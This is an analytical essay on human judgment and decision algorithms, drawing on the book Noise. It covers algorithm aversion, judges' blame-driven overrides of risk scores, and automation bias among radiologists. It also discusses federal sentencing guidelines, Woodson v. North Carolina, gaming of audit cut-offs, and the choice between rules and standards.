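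Suppose an algorithm is always off by 10, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 24 the other half. The person's average error is 12, which is worse than the algorithm's. The book's error equation averages the squared errors, which widens the gap, giving 288 for the person and 100 for the algorithm. But if someone's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the person is the better choice, with an average displeasure of 2.4 against 3.2 for the algorithm.

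Whether this preference is a mistake depends on the consequences of errors. Choosing the person makes sense in a contest that rewards only exact answers, but not for an insurer that loses money on every bad quote. In one of the experiments, according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants paid extra for a model that was more likely to be perfect, even though it performed no better on average than the alternatives and offered no higher expected earnings.

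The researchers also varied how predictable the task was. The less predictable it was, the more often participants chose their own forecasts, even though the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. If this is also true in investing and medicine, people will resist algorithms in fields where nobody can forecast well and an algorithm's mistakes are easy to find.

### Choosing AI to avoid being judged

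Some people prefer an algorithm because of how other people have treated them. *Unveiling coping mechanisms in marketplace discrimination* (Talebi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) reports three laboratory studies and a field study. Talebi and a co-author describe the field study in Technomedia's *Les victimes de discrimination choisissent les recommandations basées sur l'IA* (2026). People on a university campus applied for loans through supposed loan agents who worked for the researchers. Some applicants had to rate their own skin colour on the form. The agents turned everyone down, and the applicants who had rated their skin colour said they felt discriminated against. When the researchers later offered everyone a choice of evaluator, those applicants were significantly more likely to choose an AI "devoid of emotions".

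The researchers attribute this to embarrassment, and found that the effect faded when people consumed in private. Vereckey, writing for MIT Sloan, describes a study in which people similarly weighed an adviser's expertise against the fear of being judged. Participants generally saw humans as more competent, but that advantage could disappear when participants had something embarrassing to reveal.

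A woman who prefers an algorithm to recruiters she thinks are biased can end up worse off. If the algorithm has learned their bias but not their noise (the random variation in their judgments), she may lose the chance that one of them would have happened to favor her.

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, say that rejecting an algorithm looks like a serious mistake when it is known to outperform people, may or may not be one when nobody knows which is better, and seems right when people do better. They also list motives that have little to do with accuracy, such as wanting to stay in control. A driver who enjoys finding her own way isn't wrong to ignore a navigation app if she accepts arriving late. That defence is weaker for a judge or a doctor, whose mistakes harm other people.

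### Blame for the mistakes people can see

Sibony told Kienbaum about a second mechanism, which doesn't depend on anyone's feelings about machines. A judge who frees a defendant whom the algorithm rated risky will "look like a fool" if the defendant fails to return. If she jails someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody will ever see the mistake. The four combinations look like this:

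| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | If the judge's decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | The defendant absconds, but the judge can point to the algorithm |
| Release | Detain | Nobody finds out |
| Detain | Release | The defendant absconds, and the judge takes the blame |
| Detain | Detain | Nobody finds out |

Detaining someone is safe for the judge whatever the algorithm recommends. The recommendation changes only the risk of being blamed for releasing someone, which falls when the algorithm recommends release and rises when it recommends detention. A judge who cares about blame will therefore override the algorithm mainly by detaining people it recommends releasing.

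Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each detain 30 of 100 defendants, 20 of whom are the same people. If the judge follows every recommendation to detain and also jails the ten others who worry her, she detains 40, a third more than either would alone.

Lending works the same way. A credit officer who approves a loan against the algorithm's advice has to answer for it if the borrower defaults, but a refused applicant never gets the chance to show that he would have repaid.

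Sibony offered no data for this, but Kentucky's judges released more defendants in some counties after the state introduced risk scores, which fits the idea that a low score protects a judge from blame. By this argument, compliance is also a poor measure of trust, because a judge may obey a cautious algorithm she thinks is wrong and overrule a lenient one she thinks is right.

### Who should have the last word

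Speaking alone at a conference in April 2018, Kahneman said, "You can combine humans and machines, provided that machines have the last word," as reported by Relihan in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?* He thought that people override algorithms too often, based on biased, inaccurate and noisy impressions. But he accepted that people could step in during emergencies, for example if a bank's algorithm approves a loan and an employee notices that the applicant has been arrested for fraud.

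That exception lets a person make the final decision in some cases, and chapter 10 of *Noise* makes a similar one. A model may predict well who will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg can make a better prediction about that person. Sibony gave a medical example in his June 2026 interview with Yeranossian, saying that AI is far better than radiologists at reading X-rays, but that radiologists still have to interpret the image in light of everything else about the patient.

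So the disagreement is largely about how often people should override. In a yes-or-no decision, an override helps only if the algorithm was wrong. Suppose it is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and a person overrides it in 45. Even if she catches all 20 mistakes, she also reverses 25 correct decisions, so errors rise from 20 to 25. Anyone who overrides more than twice as often as the algorithm errs makes the results worse, however good their judgment. Overriding less often can still do harm if people pick the wrong cases.

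There is some evidence that people override algorithms often. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast students' results on a maths test and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group could use the model if they agreed to overrule it in no more than 10 of 20 cases. Those who accepted changed 8.5 forecasts on average, far more than if they had overruled the model only in rare emergencies.

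But the same experiment shows that an employer who allows no overrides can discourage people from using the model. Only 32% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 73% when they could overrule half of them and 76% when they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Both groups that could make changes forecast more accurately than the group that couldn't, because more of them relied on the model.

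Limiting the size of adjustments also limits how much error they can add. People who chose the model and could move its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 4.7 on average, so their average error could exceed the model's by at most 4.7 percentiles. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made no difference to how many people used the model. An organisation could therefore let its staff make small changes and lose little accuracy. This works better for a price or a score than for bail, where the only options are release and detention. An employer can also require staff to follow the algorithm, but it then loses any information that they have and the algorithm lacks.

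### The algorithm that staff could understand

In a field experiment at a fashion company, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) found that people trusted an algorithm less when they could see how it worked (*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*). Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

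Tapestry's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. For half the decisions, they received recommendations from a simple algorithm, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received them from an opaque machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. The allocators accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower sales.

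The researchers then interviewed 14 employees. When the simple algorithm recommended something surprising, allocators made up a story about what had gone wrong in the calculation and corrected for it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". It resembles the internal signal in chapter 11, because a coherent story made people confident in a worse decision. Allocators couldn't do this with the opaque model, and they also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

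That last detail makes the result harder to interpret, because the two algorithms differed in more than how easy they were to understand. The result also doesn't justify keeping algorithms secret from everyone. An auditor looking for group bias needs to see how a model works, even if the person who uses it every day is better off not tinkering with it.

### Trusting an algorithm too much

Staff who accept recommendations because they can't question them will presumably accept bad ones too. The French data protection authority warned that people who face hard choices may hand over part of their judgment and treat a tool as an "oracle" (CNIL, 2024).

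In a 2023 study of 27 radiologists, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured how much deferring to an AI can harm accuracy. They showed the radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45%. Real tools are wrong much less often, but a person assigned to catch their errors can't do so if she defers to them.

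In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people working with an AI often do worse than the AI would alone. This supports Kahneman's position when the AI is good. The finding doesn't help an organisation that doesn't yet know whether its AI is good, and the radiologists' results suggest that the organisation shouldn't count on its staff to be able to tell.

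### Sibony's position in 2026

Sibony's latest book, *Faut-il encore décider ?* ("Do we still need to decide?"; Hazan and Sibony, 2026), is about human decisions in the age of AI and the division of labour between people and machines. The publisher first announced it as *Qui doit décider ?* ("Who should decide?"). Sibony discussed the subject with the magazine L'Express in February 2026. Berbon (2026), in *Décider à l'ère de l'IA*, reports his view that some models already make better decisions than people, that this will increasingly be the case, and that the difficulty is knowing when to delegate and when to stay in charge. The headline quotes him as saying that people will have to accept trusting AI.

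Sibony doesn't think people need to understand a tool to trust it. He told Yeranossian that people who trusted only what they understood would still be living in the Stone Age. He also doesn't worry much about losing skills in general. He has no sense of direction and relies on Google Maps, which he considers harmless for him but not for a marine behind enemy lines. By the same reasoning, anyone whose job is to override an algorithm needs to keep the skill of judging without it.

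Sibony thinks AI is good at questions that have a correct answer, so he would leave other kinds of work to humans. He listed six things he thinks AI will never be able to do: build relationships, take initiative, ask good questions, care for and motivate people, act ethically, and apply practical common sense. His example of the last was a conference organiser who taped down a cable so that he wouldn't trip. He said he could be wrong about any of these predictions.

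Whether or not those predictions come true, Sibony thinks people who use AI have an ethical duty to answer for the decisions they make with it, and to resist saying that the machine decided. Even if AI decides better than they would, somebody has to choose when to use it and which system to use. He also complained about young graduates who pass on an AI's answer without taking responsibility for it.

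This is hard to reconcile with what he told Kienbaum. If a judge must answer for every defendant she releases, she has good reason to jail the ones she is unsure about. Accountability would improve her decisions only if her superiors also counted the people she detained needlessly. They could estimate that number much as the New York bail study did, by comparing her with more lenient judges, but they still wouldn't know which detainees she should have released.

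## Dignity, individual treatment and the choice between rules and standards

American judges were arguing about rules long before they were offered risk scores. In the early 1970s, a federal judge could usually choose any prison term up to a high legal maximum, and higher courts rarely reviewed the choice. Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, called this power "terrifying and intolerable" in his book *Criminal Sentences* (1973). He wanted a commission to write binding rules and suggested that judges use computers to help them think in an orderly way. Sibony and his co-authors begin Chapter 1 of *Noise* with Frankel and say that much of the book generalises his argument.

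### Sentencing guidelines, before and after 2005

Frankel argued from anecdotes, but he also helped to organise an experiment that supported them. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes how fifty federal judges in and around New York read identical files and chose a sentence for each. In one case, the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while the most lenient chose 3 years. The judges disagreed across the whole range, so a few eccentrics couldn't account for the disparity.

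Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984, and the guidelines it called for took effect in November 1987. They use a grid of 258 boxes. The judge finds the row for the seriousness of the crime and the column for the offender's record, and the box where they meet gives a range of months. The top of each range was only about 25% above the bottom, and judges could go outside it only in limited circumstances.

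Many courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so over many cases any differences in average sentences should come from the judges themselves. Anderson and colleagues used this random assignment to measure the guidelines' effect. The expected gap between two judges' average sentences fell from 17% just before the guidelines to 11% in their early years. In months, the gap fell only from 4.9 to 3.9, because sentences had become longer. Kate Stith, one of the three researchers, was also a leading critic of the guidelines, so the finding is hard to dismiss as advocacy.

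In 2005, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that mandatory sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and it made them advisory. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, found that before the ruling, a defendant who drew a judge one standard deviation harsher than average received 2.6 extra months. The figure was 5.3 months after two decisions in 2007 loosened higher courts' control over sentences. (*Noise* gives the first figure as 2.8 months and reports that it doubled.) The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) compared judges within 30 cities and found that, on its measure, the average spread between judges in the same city rose from 18.2 soon after the ruling to 27.6 about a decade later. The spread widened in 25 of the 30 cities.

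Mandatory guidelines reduced noise, and noise grew again when judges regained their freedom, but sentences did not necessarily get worse. Law360 quotes the law professor Douglas Berman as saying that judges mostly used their freedom to be more lenient than "overly severe guidelines". Suppose the mandatory guidelines made sentences 4.6 months too long on average and the judges then removed exactly that excess. Under the error equation, the mean squared error would be about 28 both before (2.6² + 4.6²) and afterwards (5.3²). If the guidelines were any harsher than that, and judges still removed the whole excess, the noisier system was more accurate. This calculation counts only the differences between judges' averages and, like the equation, assumes that a right answer exists.

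The book also treats it as settled that the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew after 2005, but specialists still dispute this. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last*, supports the claim, finding that Black defendants received sentences 2 months longer than comparable white defendants after the ruling. Baron-Evans and Stith (2012), in *Booker Rules*, argue that discretion had made sentencing racially fairer and that the commission's contrary study left out important variables.

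Prosecutors can also be a source of noise. The published version of Yang's study, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (2014), found that they seem to decide whether to bring charges with a mandatory minimum sentence partly based on which judge has the case. Tighter rules for judges would not constrain that choice. Arnold Kling, reviewing *Noise* for Econlib, makes a similar point by analogy with factory quality control, where fixing an early stage usually prevents more defects than fixing a late one. He would rather make enforcement more reliable than work on sentencing.

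### Why judges and critics resisted

In a 2010 survey, 75% of federal trial judges preferred the advisory guidelines and 3% preferred the mandatory ones. Kahneman, interviewed alone in *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (Frueh, 2022), attributed such resistance to a tradition in which justice is whatever an experienced and ethical person decides with full knowledge of the circumstances. Evidence of noise threatens that idea because equally experienced people with the same knowledge decide differently.

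Stith and the federal judge José Cabranes defended the judges' side most fully in *Fear of Judging* (1998). They argue that no mechanical procedure can satisfy justice, because whoever draws up the grid has to decide in advance which facts will matter, and the judge learns that only from the case. *Noise* quotes them as saying that sentencing needs "insight" and "equity" rather than blindness.

According to Wright in *Rules for Sentencing Revolutions*, they also attacked the idea of disparity itself. Two sentences are unjustifiably different only if the cases are alike in every relevant way, and what is relevant depends on the purpose of punishment. Suppose two men with the same record commit the same robbery, and one has since beaten the addiction that drove him to it. A judge who wants to keep dangerous people off the streets has a reason to give that man less time, but a judge who wants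 to deter other robbers may not. The philosopher Ruth Chang made the same point to Sunstein at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, saying that nobody can call two cases alike without first making a moral judgment about which differences count. She added that a good bail judge considers other things besides risk, such as whether a defendant who has informed on his gang would be safe if released.

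This is a good argument against a crude grid but a weaker defence of the old system. The fifty judges in Frankel's experiment read the same files, so differences between defendants could not explain why their sentences varied. The judges may have had different purposes in sentencing, but then the purpose for which a defendant was punished depended on chance. Wright accepts much of the case against the guidelines but thinks judges acting alone would fail just as badly, since each sees individual cases and none can coordinate the whole system.

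The strongest legal statement of the opposing case is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). Four men took part in robbing a shop, and one of them shot the cashier dead. James Woodson, who had been drinking heavily, sat outside in the car with a rifle. By his account, another of the men, Luby Waxton, had forced him to come along by hitting him and threatening to kill him. North Carolina law required a death sentence for first-degree murder, so Woodson received the same sentence as Waxton, who by most accounts had fired the shot. A third man, who had gone into the shop with Waxton, was allowed to plead guilty to lesser charges and escaped execution.

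The Court set the death sentences aside. Three justices wrote that the law treated people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass", and that respect for humanity requires a court to consider the offender's character and circumstances before sentencing him to death. They limited this requirement to capital cases and called individual sentencing for prison terms "simply enlightened policy", so *Woodson* does not support a constitutional objection to guidelines.

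The case also shows that a rule can look strict and still leave room for discretion. North Carolina had made death sentences mandatory because the Court ruled in 1972 against leaving them to juries' unguided discretion. But jurors facing a mandatory sentence had often refused to convict murderers who they thought should live. The justices concluded that the law had "papered over" the problem, because the outcome would now depend on which juries were willing to defy it.

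Kahneman's answer, in his interview with Frueh, was to allow for "deal-breakers", facts important enough to settle a case by themselves. He distrusted the other details of a case, because people weigh them improperly and often make worse decisions as they learn more. Threats against Woodson's life would surely qualify as a deal-breaker. But a legislature that lists deal-breakers in advance will miss some, and letting each judge decide what counts as one would bring back noise.

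### Whether a hearing has a price

Sibony and his co-authors accept that people value individualised treatment, a decision made after someone has considered their circumstances and listened to them. But they argue in chapter 27 that it makes decisions less consistent. When judges are free to respond to what a defendant tells them, one judge may respond differently from another, so similar cases end in different sentences.

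*Questioning Blackmun's Thesis*, a simulation study, suggests that sentencing guidelines can often make sentences both more uniform and fairer. Guidelines make sentences less fair when they ignore something relevant about a defendant, but fairer when they remove differences between judges. In the simulations, the second effect was comparatively large and could often outweigh the first.

That is a good answer to anyone who sees a hearing as a way of reaching better decisions, or as one good thing among several. Some people hold instead that the state owes a person a hearing before it harms him, even if hearings make its decisions less accurate. For them, the point of a hearing is to treat the defendant as someone who can answer for himself. The answer doesn't address this view because it weighs the benefits of hearings against their drawbacks, and these people think the state would owe the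 hearing even if the drawbacks were greater.

Still, a duty to listen doesn't justify all the discretion that judges want. It presumably requires that what the defendant says can affect his sentence, but the effect need not depend on which judge he happened to draw. Three judges could hear him, write down their sentences separately and impose the average. This would reduce the noise, as averaging does with underwriters' quotes, and he would still have spoken to everyone who decides his sentence, though it would take three judges' time.

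A defendant who gets 20 years when another judge would have given him 3 also has a complaint about dignity, since his sentence depends on the judge's character as much as his own. Chapter 28 says that noise can sometimes count as a violation of rights. If that is correct, both sides are making claims about what the state owes people. The authors would then be understating their own case by putting it in terms of prices.

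Reviewers disagree about how seriously to take these objections. A 2021 review on the Bayesian Investor blog calls the book "maybe a bit too polite" to them. The reviewer expects most of them to look petty once someone measures the cost of noise, and he ridicules the idea that dignity is priceless. Mishra gives the objections more weight, saying that discretion can support morale and creativity, and that the people who design and own algorithms can tilt them toward their own interests. The first reviewer is right that dignity can't outweigh everything. But he also admits that estimates of the cost of noise are very noisy, which makes it hard to weigh that cost against dignity.

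### Letting values change

Chapter 27 also raises the objection that rules can freeze today's values, while discretion lets them change gradually. The history in *Woodson* is a good test of this objection. In 1791, every American state made death the automatic sentence for certain crimes. Jurors disliked this almost from the start and often acquitted people who were plainly guilty. States responded by reducing the number of capital crimes, then divided murder into degrees, and from 1838 began letting juries choose the sentence. The justices cited these changes as evidence of "evolving standards of decency".

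Legislators did learn from the inconsistent verdicts that values had changed, as the objection predicts. But the authors reply that organisations can revise their rules, as the legislatures did. Revision protects everyone at once, not just the defendant in front of a merciful jury. The early jurors also had no discretion over sentences, and they made their views known by refusing to convict. A strict rule therefore doesn't necessarily silence the people who apply it, but a fixed algorithm might, because it would convict whenever the rule required it.

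Revision can be slow, though. *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing* (Meixner, 2026) reports that the federal guidelines for years discouraged judges from considering a traumatic childhood or untreated mental illness in most cases. The commission removed that guidance only in 2025, 38 years after the first guidelines, and didn't replace it. Judges may now give a defendant's background whatever weight they like, which Meixner calls "a new lawlessness". He would presumably have preferred a revised rule to no rule.

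### Gaming a known cut-off

People who know a rule can also obey its wording while defeating its purpose. Suppose a tax agency gives each return one point for every $1,000 of expenses claimed, and audits every return that scores above 10. A cheat who knows this can falsely claim $10,000, score exactly 10, and keep the money because nobody audits him.

If the agency instead draws a new cut-off for each return, anywhere from 5 to 15 with equal probability, a false claim of $10,000 has a 50% chance of an audit, so on average it gains the cheat nothing. His best choice is to claim $5,000, the most he can claim without risk, so the random cut-off halves the fraud.

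The agency could get the same result openly by fixing the cut-off at $5,000, but it would have to do more audits. If honest claims are spread evenly between $0 and $20,000, it would audit 75% of honest taxpayers, compared with 50% under the random cut-off. But the random cut-off means that two honest people who each claim $9,000 can be treated differently purely by luck, which is noise that the agency has created on purpose.

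Unpredictable penalties can deter in a similar way. People who dislike risk will fear a 50% chance of a $2,000 fine more than a certain fine of $1,000, though people who enjoy risk may fear it less. A legislature can deter both groups more strongly by raising the certain fine.

The authors again respond to gaming by saying that an organisation can revise a rule when people get around it. This works best where evasion is visible and slow to spread. If the agency changes its cut-off every year, cheats have to learn it again, but so do honest people trying to plan, and two identical returns filled in a year apart get different treatment. Keeping the cut-off secret avoids the yearly changes, but cheats can work it out by comparing who was audited, and an honest taxpayer can't check that the agency followed its own rule. With the lottery, the agency can at least publish its method and the odds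 while hiding only the next draw.

Some rules leave little room for gaming. A driver who slows to 65 miles per hour to avoid a fine is doing what the speed limit was meant to make drivers do. Gaming becomes a problem when a rule measures a stand-in for what its makers care about, as the tax agency's score does. Finding a better measure may therefore do more good than keeping a bad one secret.

### Choosing between a rule and a standard

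Chapter 28 treats these disputes as a practical choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles cases in advance. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves the person who applies it to work out what it means. The chapter recommends comparing the cost of making decisions and the cost of errors under each. Sunstein, speaking alone at Oxford, described the choice between a simple algorithm and a human judge in the same terms.

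Disability benefits are one of the chapter's examples of the difference between standards and rules. American law pays benefits to people whose condition prevents them from doing substantial work. This is a standard, and officials can easily disagree about who meets it. Since 1979, the Social Security Administration has settled many claims with a grid based on age, education, work experience and the heaviest work the claimant can still do. Under the grid, a 55-year-old with limited education and only unskilled experience who can do nothing heavier than light work counts as disabled, but an otherwise identical 52-year-old does not.

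Writing such a grid is expensive, but using it is cheap. Let *F* be the cost of writing the rule, *n* the number of claims, *d* the cost of deciding one, *e* the share decided wrongly and *L* the average cost of a mistake. The rule is the better choice when

$$n\left[(d_{\text{standard}}-d_{\text{rule}})-L\,(e_{\text{rule}}-e_{\text{standard}})\right] > F$$

Suppose the grid costs $3 million to write and cuts the cost of deciding a claim from $500 to $200. If it makes no more mistakes than officials did, it pays for itself after 10,000 claims. If it gets two more claims in every hundred wrong, at $5,000 a mistake, it pays for itself after 15,000. If it gets six more wrong, it never does.

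The hard part is choosing *L*. Refusing someone who can't work does a different kind of harm from paying someone who can, and the formula leaves out the hearing that some people think claimants are owed. American law partly addresses that concern. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed the agency to use the grid because claimants still get a hearing about their own abilities, though they can't reopen the general question of whether jobs exist for people like them.

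The formula also leaves out the effect on the people who apply the rule. Kling sees a tension in the book's advice to pick open-minded judges and then make them follow strict procedures, because such people may dislike the procedures enough to avoid the job. He concludes that reducing noise "amounts to asking humans to behave like machines", and that machines will be better at it. Kahneman conceded to Frueh that demoralisation and bureaucracy are real risks.

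"Algorithms work as rules, not standards," the authors write, and a machine-learning model for disability claims would be an extremely detailed rule. It could use hundreds of facts where the grid uses four, so it might distinguish between two 52-year-olds whom the grid treats alike. This weakens the complaint that rules are crude. But each fact's weight would still be fixed in advance, and anything missing from the file would count for nothing unless a person could override the model. Language models blur the distinction between rules and standards. An employer can tell one to reject "unreasonable" expense claims, and the model then has to give the word a meaning, as an official applying a standard would.

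Standards also survive politically because a group that can't agree on a rule can often agree on a standard and leave the disagreement to whoever applies it. For example, Wright describes how the Sentencing Reform Act was backed by an odd coalition of liberals worried about judges who discriminated and conservatives worried about judges who were too soft. They agreed to end "unwarranted" disparities, but Congress never defined the word, as Anderson and colleagues point out, so the commission had to decide what it meant.

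When officials applying such a standard disagree, some of the noise comes from a disagreement the legislature never settled. A noise audit can measure this noise, but a rule can remove it only if someone makes the choice the legislature avoided. If an agency buys an algorithm instead, the algorithm's designers may make that choice, with less authority than a judge and without having to give reasons to the person affected.
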